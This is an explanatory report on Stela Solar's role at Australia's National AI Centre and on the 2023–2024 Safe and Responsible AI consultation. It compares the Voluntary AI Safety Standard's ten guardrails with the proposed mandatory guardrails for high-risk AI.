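# Stela Solar on Australia's Safe and Responsible AI consultation and AI guardrails

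## Who is Stela Solar, and what was Australia deciding?

Stela Solar is an Australian technology executive who was the first director of the National AI Centre, from January 2022 to November 2024. The Centre is the government body that promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by Australian business. During her tenure, the Australian government was deciding whether to rely on voluntary guidance for the safe use of AI or to make some precautions compulsory. It asked the public for views in June 2023 and gave a first, partial answer in January 2024. The Centre had no power to make this decision, but it was responsible for writing voluntary guidance.

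### From Microsoft to the National AI Centre

Solar's background is in selling technology. She has degrees in commerce and in interaction design, and she worked for two technology distributors and a web security start-up before joining Microsoft, according to *Ms Stela Solar*, her staff profile at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. She spent ten years at Microsoft, three in Sydney and seven in Seattle. Her last title there was global director of AI solution sales and strategy, according to Trend (2021), who interviewed her for CSIRO. On 14 December 2021, CSIRO (2021) announced that she would return to Sydney to lead the new centre from late January. Sadler reports in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre* that the government had committed $53.8 million over four years to set it up inside Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm.

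CSIRO said the Centre's task was to drive business adoption of AI by coordinating the country's AI expertise, and to lower the barriers that small and medium firms face. Responsible AI, meaning AI that is safe, fair, transparent and accountable, was one of its three opening themes, along with "AI at scale" and diversity and inclusion. For responsible AI, CSIRO's *FAQ* said the Centre would offer businesses "gold standard principles, tools and practices". In a 2023 interview with Andrea Macdonald, *Stela Solar Leads A "World First in AI"*, Solar said the mission was to "accelerate positive adoption of AI across Australia".

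None of this involved making or enforcing rules. The Centre's current website, run by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states "We don't regulate AI", and the remit CSIRO published at the start included no power to inspect companies, order changes or impose fines.

That matters for interpreting anything Solar said in office. When she recommended guidance, she was recommending what her organisation produced, which doesn't show that she thought guidance was enough or legislation was a bad idea. Silence about legislation is just as hard to interpret, because Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, and the industry department led that work, and only Parliament could pass a law. Announcements by Husic or the department are therefore not evidence of her opinion either. Her remarks also tend to start from adoption. Before she began the job, she told Trend that the countries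 with guidelines and a coordinated vision for AI benefit most from it, because these become "the highways for trusted innovation". She was arguing for guidelines there, but not saying whether they should be mandatory.

In the May 2024 budget, the government decided to bring the Centre into the industry department as its "flagship organisation for engaging with industry", in the words of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25*. The transfer took effect on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*, and put the Centre in the same department that was working on possible mandatory rules. Solar left on 15 November 2024, according to the reporter Brandon How in *Gig guide*. InnovationAus' *Gig Guide* later reported that she joined the consultancy Accenture as its AI lead the same month.

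### Guidance, standards and regulation

The Australian debate involves three kinds of instrument, whose names people often use loosely. The instruments differ in who writes them, who has to follow them and what happens to those who don't.

Voluntary guidance is advice that organisations can ignore without penalty, although the ordinary law still applies to any harm they cause. It usually comes from a government body, an industry association or a research institute. Australia's best-known example in 2023 was its set of AI Ethics Principles, eight short statements on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The government announced them in 2019 as part of a voluntary framework, and a number of businesses then tried them out in a pilot that the industry department oversaw, according to CEDA, an economic think tank. The principles aimed for safer and fairer outcomes,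 less harm to the people whom AI affects, and high ethical standards in design. These aims were too broad to tell a company, for example, which test of fairness to run. *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, by the law firm Mallesons, called the framework "aspirational" and compared it unfavourably with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which gives organisations detailed methods for reducing risk.

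Technical standards supply that sort of detail. Experts, mostly from industry, settle them by consensus in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and Standards Australia. For instance, one document that Standards Australia adopted in 2022 describes techniques for measuring bias in AI systems, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, noted. A standard isn't binding by itself, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a supplier that falls short may lose the work. A legislature can also write it into law, so that the law's penalties apply. The European Union took a middle course in its AI Act, which lets companies use technical standards to show that they comply with legal duties.

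Regulation is law that Parliament passes, or that a regulator makes under powers Parliament has given it. Everyone it covers must comply, and those who do not can face penalties or court orders. *An AI balancing act*, by the lawyers Mellis and Thomas (2023), describes the usual trade-off: companies know what is required of them and the public has firmer grounds for trust, but a statute is slower to change than a code and may add cost or discourage innovation.

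These approaches overlap. In co-regulation, for example, an industry writes its own code and legislation sets penalties for breaching it. A measure can also start as voluntary and become mandatory later. Mellis and Thomas pointed out that this was Britain's plan at the time for its own AI principles.

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the Centre published in September 2024, has a confusing name. It is guidance in the sense used here, since a government body wrote it and no standards organisation adopted it. When Solar left, Husic praised her team for developing "Australia's first set of AI safety standards", which a reader could easily take to mean technical standards or rules.

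### The discussion paper of June 2023

Australia had no law specifically about AI in mid-2023. The previous government had opened a consultation on the subject in March 2022, through a taskforce in the prime minister's department, but the paper that was supposed to identify possible reforms never appeared, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's public release, the industry department tried again with a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*.

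Many existing laws applied to companies that used AI. Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) listed areas of law that the department had identified, including privacy, consumer protection, copyright, online safety, discrimination and criminal law, along with special regimes for medical products, cars, aviation and finance. AI companies had already broken some of these laws. Clearview AI, for example, which sells facial recognition, had breached Australian privacy law by collecting people's biometric data from the internet without telling them.

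The department's first concern was whether all this was enough. The Australian Government described the paper's focus as finding "potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape" and asked for views on whether Australia needed further responses, regulatory or otherwise. The paper left out AI's effects on jobs, national security and intellectual property, as well as purely military uses. In *Safe and responsible AI*, the release that accompanied the paper, Husic said Australia already had some safeguards and that it was appropriate to consider whether they were "fit for purpose".

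The department asked the public 20 questions, all listed in *Mind the Gap*, a summary by the law firm Cornwalls. They included which risks existing regulation failed to cover, whether Australia should ban some uses of AI, and how any scheme should treat general-purpose systems such as large language models. Several were about a "risk-based approach", in which the demands on an organisation rise with the harm its AI could do. The department attached a draft of this approach with three tiers.

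| Tier | Possible impact | Examples in the draft | What the organisation would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters; chess programs; chatbots that direct customers to services | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | First assessment of a loan applicant; tools for hiring and evaluating staff; chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Fuller self-assessment, plain-language notices, extra risk management |
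| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots; self-driving cars that make decisions in real time | Impact assessment with outside expert review, published explanations, extra risk management |

The top tier was narrow, and its examples were machines that could injure or kill. Hiring tools were in the middle tier, where a company would assess itself. The European Union's proposed list of high-risk uses included recruitment, access to education and law enforcement, so the same hiring software could have been high-risk in Europe and medium-risk in Australia. In *Calculated risk*, the lawyer North (2023) noted that the Australian draft, unlike the European model, also had no tier for uses so dangerous that they are banned. North also pointed out a practical difficulty with requiring a human to sign off on important AI decisions. The department itself had acknowledged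 that this could be too burdensome where a system makes very large numbers of decisions.

The tiers specified how much an organisation should do, but not whether it could be compelled to do it. In its last question, the department asked whether the approach should be "a voluntary or self-regulation tool or be mandated through regulation". It also asked whether the answer should differ between public and private organisations, and between those who build AI (developers) and those who use it (deployers). Elsewhere in the paper, it had laid out possible measures on a scale from voluntary to regulatory. Many of them, including technical standards and independent checks on AI systems, could be either voluntary or mandatory. The government had to decide both what good practice is and whether to require it, and a person could have a firm view on the first question without having one on the second.

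### The interim response of January 2024

Submissions were due by 26 July, though the government later said the consultation ran until 4 August. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. It also counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. The government published its response on 17 January 2024.

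Almost all submitters wanted the government to act against the harms of AI, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). They broadly agreed that voluntary commitments by companies were "insufficient" for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI act, like those the EU, Canada and South Korea were pursuing. Submitters named at least ten bodies of existing law that might need updating. For example, it was unclear whether a person who makes a deepfake could be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct.

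Submitters generally supported a risk-based approach but had many reservations about how it would work. Some warned that companies assessing themselves would underestimate their risks, and that predefined categories fit poorly with general-purpose models whose uses nobody can foresee. Few wanted heavy rules for everything, and many gave examples, such as parcel screening and internal business processes, that they thought should be exempt from extra requirements.

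People who write submissions on AI policy are not a representative sample of the public. The government also described the balance of opinion in phrases such as "almost all" and "broadly", so the figures show how many took part but not how many held each view. The agreement on voluntary commitments is still significant because it includes at least some of the industry groups that would have to follow mandatory rules.

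The government accepted much of the diagnosis. It found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it happened, and that some harms in high-risk settings could be difficult or impossible to reverse. It said it would consider mandatory guardrails (required practices) for organisations that develop or deploy AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings", and would leave low-risk uses "largely unimpeded". The possible requirements came under three headings:

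- Testing could cover checks before and after release, including by independent experts, along with continuing audits and reports of security weaknesses.
- Transparency could mean telling people when they are dealing with AI, labelling AI-generated content, and publishing information about a system's limits and the data behind it.
- Accountability could involve naming a person responsible for AI safety, and training for developers and deployers in certain settings.

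The government had not yet defined "high-risk" for Australia or decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one. It also recognised a need to consider specific obligations for general-purpose models and the most advanced "frontier" models.

The government started three pieces of work at once, none of them binding. It asked Solar's organisation, the National AI Centre, to work with industry on a voluntary AI safety standard. Businesses had complained that they could not find their way through the existing principles and frameworks, and the standard was meant to give them a single practical source. The industry department would examine voluntary labelling and watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated material so that others can identify it. The department was also setting up a temporary expert group to advise on options for guardrails. The centre's task was the most concrete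 in the government's response, which left compulsory measures to further consultation.

The government was inconsistent about how far it had committed itself to mandatory safeguards. In the opening summary, it said its immediate focus would be on "what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate", which assumes that some are. Further on, the focus became "whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate", and the government would work out how to implement them only "if they are". The formal list of actions is closer to the more cautious version, committing the government to consult on "the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails. In a media release of the same day, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic likewise said that the government was "now considering" them. On existing law, the later text was more definite than the summary, dropping the word "likely" from the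 claim that current laws fell short.

The government had said publicly that the existing law was not good enough and had undertaken to examine compulsory rules for high-risk AI. It had not undertaken to introduce any, and it set no date for deciding. Some readers saw a firmer commitment. In *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, Mallesons told clients that the government "will seek to regulate AI", with only the form undecided. That was a fair guess in January 2024 at where policy was heading, but it overstated what the government had promised. In a later briefing to its minister, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) summed up the interim response with the verb "consider".

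## What has Solar said about guidance, standards and regulation?

Solar made her fullest public statements about AI rules in the first half of 2023, most of them before the government released its discussion paper in June. She was mainly concerned that businesses lacked practical guidance on using AI responsibly. She expected international standards and foreign laws to make the problem urgent, and she wrote that both were needed.

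### The Responsible AI Network

In March 2023, Husic launched the Responsible AI Network, a partnership through which the National AI Centre offered businesses advice and training on responsible AI. Just before the launch, Solar told the news site InnovationAus that the reason for the network was a "wave of standards" coming from ISO that would "catch the commercial sector by surprise" (Brookes, *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*). ISO was then preparing several AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI.

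Three of the network's nine founding partners represent businesses: the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia. The others were CEDA, Standards Australia, The Ethics Centre and three research organisations: Data61, Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The partners were to provide guidance on what the Centre called six pillars: law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology.

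Solar discussed most of the pillars in a podcast with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, recorded at about the same time. According to the transcript, BusinessThink's *Ethical AI*, she put law first because "all responsible AI starts off with the law". She said standards would help companies improve their practices and ethical principles would help them in unfamiliar situations. Governance covered how a company oversees its AI, and leadership covered the questions its executives should ask. She was talking about existing law, and she presented guidance as an addition to it.

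Brookes reported that no consumer or worker groups had joined the network. Its initial focus was on businesses, and the Centre was still looking for partners. Community organisations could influence the Centre's work through its three "think tanks". Solar told Macdonald that these had 57 members from industry, academia, government and community organisations, who met every month to find gaps and choose projects. But none of the partners supplying the network's expertise represented employees or customers, whose interests can differ from a company's. For example, a company buying hiring software may want a test to run before using it, while a rejected applicant may care more about getting an explanation and a way to challenge the result.

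The network planned to start with guidance, but Solar told Brookes that it might eventually develop something more structured, such as a voluntary code. A code goes further than advice because companies that sign it make a promise that others can hold them to. Neither the Centre nor its partners could bind anyone to a code, but governments can make the same kind of content compulsory, at least for their own staff. According to a news report carried by Gradient Institute, New South Wales already required its state agencies to apply the state's AI ethics principles to every project with an AI component, while the federal principles were optional.

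In *Govt prepared to step in with AI regulation*, an article about Husic, Information Age described the network as "a form of industry self-regulation" and said the hope was that it could help AI spread while keeping people safe. At the launch, Solar spoke instead of helping companies "respond to an evolving regulatory landscape", in the words of CSIRO's release, which suggests she expected more rules to come from elsewhere.

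### "Welcomed, and needed"

Solar's clearest endorsement of regulation is in *How responsible AI can give a competitive advantage to your business*, an article she wrote for the business site SmartCompany soon after the launch. She listed three changes under way around the world: the ISO standards, the European Union's then-proposed AI Act, and several frameworks for checking AI risks. She called them "welcomed, and needed", but added that organisations would need "major upskilling and change" to adapt.

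Solar's support for regulation extends to a binding law with heavy penalties, but it is hard to judge how much further it goes. She listed voluntary standards and a statute together, and may have valued one more than the other. Everything she named also came from outside Australia. Australian exporters have to deal with European law whatever Canberra does, and someone could welcome that law and still think Australia should wait or copy it. She concluded that Australia should be "agile to respond to regulatory developments" and keep in line with global markets.

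Solar returned to the subject in April 2023 on a podcast from the Deloitte AI Institute. In their description of the episode, the producers asked how to handle "self-governance versus growing regulations" and promised a discussion of how innovation can grow "within regulatory boundaries". Their wording is consistent with Solar's article, in which she treated regulation as a condition that businesses must learn to work under.

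Macdonald, who interviewed her that year, asked whether the Centre planned to set standards or rules. Solar replied that many organisations were already producing them, but that "no business is going to be going hunting around" for all the different frameworks and working out how they fit together. She described the Centre's tasks as collecting and simplifying what already existed, and commissioning new guidance where something was missing.

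In the same interview, Macdonald asked about the chances of a global charter for AI. Solar said she didn't have the answer, and brought up a recent open letter. The Future of Life Institute had published the letter in March 2023, asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. "I don't know how practical or reasonable the suggestion of a pause is," Solar said. She thought the letter had been useful anyway, because it showed "the need to go deeper into responsible AI" and to consider as a society what people want from the technology. She went on to mention guidance, best practices and frameworks. She didn't reject a pause outright, or discuss how a government could enforce one.

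### Why guidance came first

Solar told Walsh that most people who use AI have good intentions and that "most of the challenges with AI are inadvertent". Her case for guidance depends on this view. A company might, for instance, train a system on old records without realising that they reflect past discrimination. If ignorance is the main cause of harm, telling companies what to check should prevent much of it.

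Solar thought the existing advice was too abstract. When a podcast host asked whether people who work with AI should swear something like the Hippocratic Oath, she called it "a good symbolic gesture" but said the gap was "in the how". In her view, people needed to know which questions to ask and in what order. She pointed to the surgical checklist, which has reduced errors and infections in hospitals, and wanted companies to take a similarly structured approach to AI, with central oversight and a vetted set of tools.

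One of her examples shows the level of detail she had in mind. Royal Perth Hospital uses a system called HIVE to monitor patients remotely, and a board of community members advises on its use. The board meets when there is data drift, which means the data entering the system has changed enough that the system's results may no longer be reliable. Another hospital could copy this procedure, which is more specific than a principle such as "involve the community".

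In 2022, the Centre's staff visited 135 organisations on what Solar called a listening tour, and many asked for this kind of practical help. Solar told Macdonald that larger businesses were twice as likely as small and medium ones to be benefiting from AI, and that about 65% of the smaller ones were asking how to get started. In SmartCompany, she said small firms were behind partly because they are less likely to have their own data scientists or developers, or much money for expert advice. She also thought they had the most to gain, because AI could let them compete with larger companies.

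The new standards and laws made this more urgent. Solar warned in the article that supply chains would "be disrupted during this time of regulatory flux", and that firms slow to adapt might be excluded. She didn't explain how, but the obvious route is through contracts. A bank that must satisfy its own regulator, or a manufacturer that sells to Europe, can require a small supplier to meet a standard the supplier has never heard of.

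Solar expected companies that adapted early to "win market share" by earning and keeping the trust of the communities they serve. She made the same argument for Australia, saying at the launch that it had a "sliding doors moment" in which to build an advantage in responsible AI and take it to the world.

The weakest part of this reasoning is its assumption that companies want to avoid harm and just don't know how. Guidance helps those companies, but it does little about a company that knows about a problem and finds it cheaper to leave it alone. Solar's evidence was mostly what businesses had told the Centre, and a business is unlikely to volunteer that it has cut corners. The promise of market share matters because, if responsible companies do win customers, even an indifferent company has a reason to improve.

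### Can customers tell the difference?

Walsh agreed with Solar that responsibility could be a commercial advantage. He expected customers to start "voting with their feet", and pointed out that some technology companies already benefit from respecting people's privacy more than others do. Solar liked the idea of companies around the world competing over "who can do things more ethically". In June 2023, while the consultation was open, she said in Technology Decisions' *CSIRO publishes report on ethical use of AI* that businesses saw their ability to innovate with AI as "directly correlated" with their ability to earn trust.

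This competition works only if customers know which companies are responsible. Testing a system for bias and monitoring it after release cost money, and customers usually see neither. If a careless company can make the same promises as a careful one, it gets the same trust while spending less. The careful company then has less reason to keep paying for the tests.

Companies' opinions of themselves are a poor guide to whether they use AI responsibly. According to CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI*, a survey found that 82% of Australian businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly, but fewer than 24% had measures in place to make sure of it. Even if all of those with measures were among the 82%, fewer than three in ten of the businesses that believed they were responsible had them. If these companies had told customers what they believed, the customers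 would have learned very little about their actual practices.

Solar (2024), in *Doing AI well*, described one of her favourite success stories, a loan-approval service that the accounting and consulting firm EY provides to banks. EY checked its data with Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for detecting bias, and found that women were at a 7% disadvantage. It then used the toolkit to reduce the gap to 0.3%. The case supports her view that harm is often accidental and that the right tool can help. But no woman applying for a loan could have seen the bias, and EY didn't know about it until it looked. An applicant also couldn't have taken her business away from EY, because EY's customer was the bank and she didn't know EY was involved.

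Fear of bad publicity gives companies a second reason to behave well, and Solar mentioned it several times. It depends on scandals coming out, not on customers inspecting anything in advance. People are likely to notice an insulting chatbot quickly, but they may never notice a small statistical disadvantage spread over thousands of loan decisions.

The argument is much stronger for sales between businesses. A large bank can ask a supplier for test results, send in an auditor or insist on certification against a standard, all of which are difficult for an individual. This makes standards more important to Solar's case than she said. They teach companies what to do, and they can also give buyers a way to check that a supplier has done it. Laws that require testing or disclosure can do the same for the public.

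Being responsible gives a company an advantage only while its competitors are less responsible, and the network's purpose was to improve all of them. Had it fully succeeded, no Australian company would have had an edge over another, although Australian companies might still have had one over foreign rivals. The prospect of market share is therefore a reason to start early, but it isn't an argument against making the same practices compulsory later. A company that already pays for testing may be glad if its competitors have to pay too.

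### During the consultation and after

Solar is not known to have given her own view of the discussion paper, the interim response or the proposed mandatory guardrails in any article, interview or talk, either during her time at the Centre or since. Records of parliamentary hearings, where officials answer questions, could contain her view. Husic, not Solar, told journalists that the Centre would "take the lead" on the voluntary standard, according to a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

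Solar continued to speak about responsible AI in general. She contributed a list of ten everyday uses of AI to *Responsible AI* (2023), a collection from the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) and ATSE, the national academy for engineering and technological sciences. She introduced the list by saying that AI would improve outcomes for businesses and communities only through "responsible and thoughtful design, development and application".

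*Doing AI well*, in which she told the EY story, is the edited transcript of a talk Solar gave to the Royal Society of New South Wales some time after May 2023. It comes closest to the consultation's subject because she discussed how people judge risk. Solar said that public debate about AI had become "very polarising", and that businesses had told the Centre that people sometimes regarded basic uses as high-risk when they were not. Her example of a low-risk use was the software behind some of Sydney's transport and infrastructure, which she said had relied on machine learning and similar methods for 40 years.

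Solar didn't say where she would draw the line between low and high risk. She talked about loan approvals and a chatbot that interviews job applicants, both of which resemble examples in the middle tier of the government's draft. She used them to show that well-designed AI can expose or reduce human bias, and didn't discuss how much checking the law should require.

Solar was firmer about what companies should do for themselves. She said that between 30% and 40% of employees were using generative AI at work, and that 68% of those were not telling anyone. Their employers don't know which services they are using or what information they are giving away. Solar said that every organisation "must implement a generative AI policy", whatever its opinion of the technology. She also said that more than 74% of organisations worldwide were not checking their data for quality or bias. She took this as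 a reason to improve practice through the network, but someone who favoured regulation could cite it as a reason to stop relying on voluntary effort.

When Solar moved to Accenture, Husic said she had "reached thousands of organisations" through the network (*Accenture boosts AI and security practices with new senior appointments*). That doesn't show how many of them changed what they did. At Accenture, she worked on helping companies adopt generative AI. Her slides for a keynote to the mining industry, *Making reinvention real with gen AI* (Solar, 2025), listed trust among the main themes, alongside more autonomous AI and robots.

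In March 2026, Solar became chief executive of Stone & Chalk, a not-for-profit that supports technology start-ups (*Stone & Chalk appoints ex-Accenture leader Stela Solar as new CEO*, 2026). Stone & Chalk's announcement credited her with developing "nationwide AI policy instruments including the Voluntary AI Safety Standard". Solar's own comments were about collaboration and helping Australian start-ups compete globally.

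Five months later she was working on the supply-chain problem she had described in 2023. Stone & Chalk's *New Australian AI Partnership to connect homegrown AI companies with financial services* (2026) announced a programme to help Australian AI companies sell to banks, insurers and pension funds. The National AI Centre is the principal sponsor, and the country's four largest banks are among the founding partners. Solar said an eight-week course would prepare selected companies for financial regulation, the banks' purchasing requirements and "AI assurance hurdles", meaning the checks buyers make before they trust a system. Large customers like these have the staff to examine what they buy, so a small company that can demonstrate good practice has a real chance of being rewarded for it.

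## What did the voluntary standard ask for, and how did it differ from the proposed mandatory guardrails?

On 5 September 2024, the government published two lists of ten guardrails for AI. The National AI Centre's list, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, was advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The industry department's list, in a proposals paper, would become compulsory for high-risk AI if Parliament passed a law. The first nine headings were the same in both.

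### How the Centre made the Standard

The Centre developed the Standard under Solar. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), the Centre thanks three research organisations for helping to create it: Data61, Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024), the Human Technology Institute had support from the consultancy KPMG and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and concentrated on people's safety and human rights. Members of the Responsible AI Network, which by then included the consumer group Choice, also gave advice. No trade union appears among the contributors.

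Some of the same people worked on both lists of guardrails. Bill Simpson-Young, Gradient Institute's chief executive, belonged to the temporary expert group that the department consulted on the proposals paper, according to the institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*.

The Standard lists no individual author. When Solar left in November 2024, Husic praised her and "her inspiring team", according to How. His praise credits her as the head of the team, but it doesn't show which parts of the Standard she wrote or whether she agreed with all of it.

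The Centre based the Standard mainly on ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's policies, staff roles, assessments and reviews for AI, and on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of the Standard's detailed actions have a footnote citing a clause in one or the other.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources goes too far on its web page for the Standard when it tells businesses that if they comply with the Standard, "they will also comply with international laws". Neither of the two documents is a law, and the European Union's AI Act requires formal checks on high-risk systems, checks that the Standard left out.

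### The ten voluntary guardrails

The Centre wrote the first version mostly for deployers, because they had said they most needed help. It promised more detail for developers later. The text often says "must", but this only means that an organisation has to do these things if it wants to follow the Standard completely. There are more than 100 numbered actions under the ten headings:

1. Accountability: appoint a senior person to be responsible for AI, adopt a strategy and train staff. Record who is responsible for what and how the organisation will comply with the law.
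2. Risk management: decide how much risk is acceptable, then assess each system against that limit, and again whenever the system or its use changes. Record the risks, the possible harm to people and the controls.
3. Data and security: check the quality of the data and protect the system from attack. Record where the data came from, who has rights over it and how the organisation applied privacy principles.
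4. Testing: set measurable pass marks, test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. Record the pass marks and the reasons for them, the test results, and any decision that the system doesn't need an audit.
5. Human oversight: give a competent person the authority and tools to intervene. Record what oversight each system needs before anyone uses it.
6. Disclosure: tell people when AI is making decisions about them, talking to them or generating content. Record how each system does this.
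7. Challenges: give people a way to question a decision or ask for a remedy, and put someone in charge of responding. Record the process for reviewing complaints.
8. Supply chain: developers tell deployers about a system's abilities, limits and known risks, and deployers report faults back. Record in the contract who will monitor the system and fix it.
9. Records: keep an inventory of every AI system, including its owner, purpose, data, test results and review dates, so that an outsider could check whether the organisation follows the guardrails.
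10. Stakeholders: find out who the system could affect and what they need, and look for unfair bias and barriers to access. Record the groups, their needs and the points where the system could harm them.

The Centre also advised deployers to write these expectations into their supplier contracts, but a small shop buying a chatbot from a large technology company would usually have to accept the company's terms.

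### A worked example: the factory cameras

One of the Standard's four fictional examples follows ManufaxCo, a manufacturer that has built a system called SafeZone to prevent accidents. The system uses cameras to detect spills, obstructions and people entering dangerous areas, and workers can give it commands or raise an alert by voice.

ManufaxCo begins with a risk assessment (guardrail 2). It finds that SafeZone might miss hazards or stop work unnecessarily, might serve some workers less well than others, and might intrude on their privacy. The person accountable for the system then sets pass marks (guardrail 4), including these:

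- SafeZone detects more than 90% of hazards.
- Fewer than 30% of the times it stops work are unnecessary.
- It raises an alarm if something blocks a camera for more than 20 seconds.
- It understands at least 90% of spoken commands across different accents and dialects.
- It passes a privacy audit.

These figures allow many mistakes. If there were 100 hazards, SafeZone could miss nine of them, stop work 38 times when there was no hazard, and still pass the first two tests. The Standard doesn't specify whether that is good enough, so ManufaxCo has to decide and write down why.

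ManufaxCo tests SafeZone with staged hazards and blocked cameras, and runs a small pilot under full human supervision. The pilot produces too many false alarms because the lighting, camera angles and equipment differ from those in the training data. The company gets better data and tests again. Workers also report that the system has trouble recognising some accents, so the company replaces the voice software with another supplier's. The accountable managers then approve SafeZone for use.

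A month later, monitoring reveals a badly calibrated camera, which the company fixes. Accidents fall as it installs SafeZone in more warehouses, but workers report several near misses after new machinery arrives that the system was not trained on. ManufaxCo retrains the system and tests it again. Before the final installation, an independent internal team recommends moving some cameras to reduce blind spots, and the managers schedule an audit for six months later.

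The example makes a good case for monitoring, since no test before release could have covered machinery that hadn't arrived yet. It also shows how much the Standard relies on the company's own judgement, because ManufaxCo chooses the pass marks, runs the tests and approves the results without needing anyone outside to agree.

### What the proposals paper counted as high-risk

The mandatory guardrails would have applied to fewer organisations. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the department proposed that an organisation decide whether its use of AI is high-risk by considering possible harm to:

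- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar significance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

The organisation would then consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. This last step was supposed to keep out minor uses.

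The department said that software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. This was a significant change from the June 2023 draft, which had put hiring tools in the middle tier. Facial recognition could be either, depending on whether it is used to unlock a phone or to decide who can receive a government service. The department also asked whether Australia should list high-risk uses, as the EU does, and whether it should ban any uses completely.

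The department proposed to apply the guardrails to general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, however they were used. It defined these models as ones that people can use, or adapt, "for a variety of purposes". But elsewhere in the paper it said the category covered only "advanced, highly-capable" models, and it asked whether to set a threshold based on computing power. A company with a less advanced general-purpose model couldn't have been sure whether the guardrails would apply to it.

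### Comparing the two lists

The first nine guardrails have the same headings in both documents, but the mandatory versions would often have been stricter.

| Guardrail | Main difference in the mandatory version |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | The organisation would have to make its process public. The voluntary heading also says "publish", but none of the actions under it do. |
| 2. Risk management | The organisation would have to remove foreseeable risks where it could and limit the rest. The voluntary version lets it set its own tolerance. |
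| 3. Data and security | Data would have to be legal, and the organisation would have to disclose its sources. |
| 4. Testing | Developers of general-purpose models would have to test them for dangerous capabilities. |
| 5. Human oversight | Very similar. Where people can't supervise in real time, they should be able to review and reverse decisions. |
| 6. Disclosure | The duties to tell people about AI decisions and interactions would be fixed, with "best efforts" to make AI-generated content detectable. |
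| 7. Challenges | Very similar, with a duty to give people enough information to make a challenge meaningful. |
| 8. Supply chain | Developers and deployers would have to share information by law, whatever their contract said. |
| 9. Records | Authorities could demand the records. Developers training the most powerful models would have to tell the government. |
| 10. Stakeholders (voluntary) or conformity assessment (mandatory) | A different requirement: the organisation would have to demonstrate that it had followed the other guardrails. |

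A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets the rules. A developer would need one before putting a high-risk system on the market, and would have to repeat it periodically. A major change could also require a new assessment. After an assessment, the organisation would receive a certificate that it could show to the public.

SafeZone would probably have been high-risk, since its failures could injure people. ManufaxCo would have needed an assessment before it first used the system, and perhaps another after retraining it to recognise the new machinery. The department hadn't decided who would carry out these assessments, but it suggested developers, outside firms or a regulator. If ManufaxCo had been allowed to do its own assessment, the main additions would have been a formal certificate and the risk of punishment for getting it wrong.

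Under the mandatory scheme, consulting stakeholders would no longer have been a separate guardrail. The department still called engaging with them "critical", and expected organisations to consider the effects on people as part of risk management.

### Who would have enforced the rules

Ignoring the voluntary Standard carried no penalty in itself, but businesses can still be penalised for breaking existing law. The Standard cites the hotel-booking site Trivago, which had to pay $44.7 million for misleading consumers about its rankings.

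The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding:

- Option 1 was to add them to existing laws, one area at a time. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, but different regulators could interpret the guardrails differently or not make them a priority. Many of these laws also have no power to impose requirements before a product goes on sale.
- Option 2 was a framework law with a single set of definitions and guardrails. These would take effect only when Parliament or a regulator brought them into other laws, and existing regulators would enforce them. This would be more consistent, but could still leave out some developers.
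- Option 3 was an Australian AI Act, with a new regulator or an existing one with more powers. It would cover developers directly and fill the gaps between existing laws, but would need careful drafting to avoid making companies comply twice.

The department didn't say which option it preferred, although it thought the third would be the most consistent. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended the third option.

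The paper gave no amounts for fines, so nobody could yet calculate the penalty for ignoring the mandatory guardrails. Under the second option, regulators would use the penalties already in each law, so a bank could pay a larger fine than a retailer for the same failure.

### Preparing for a law that might not come

The Centre intended the two lists to work together. If the guardrails became law, a company that had adopted the Standard in 2024 would already have most of the processes and records it needed. The Centre told organisations that their records would be "the foundation to demonstrate compliance with future regulation".

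This was more useful to deployers than to developers. Developers would have done most of the work under the mandatory scheme, including the first conformity assessment, but the Standard had postponed its detailed advice for them.

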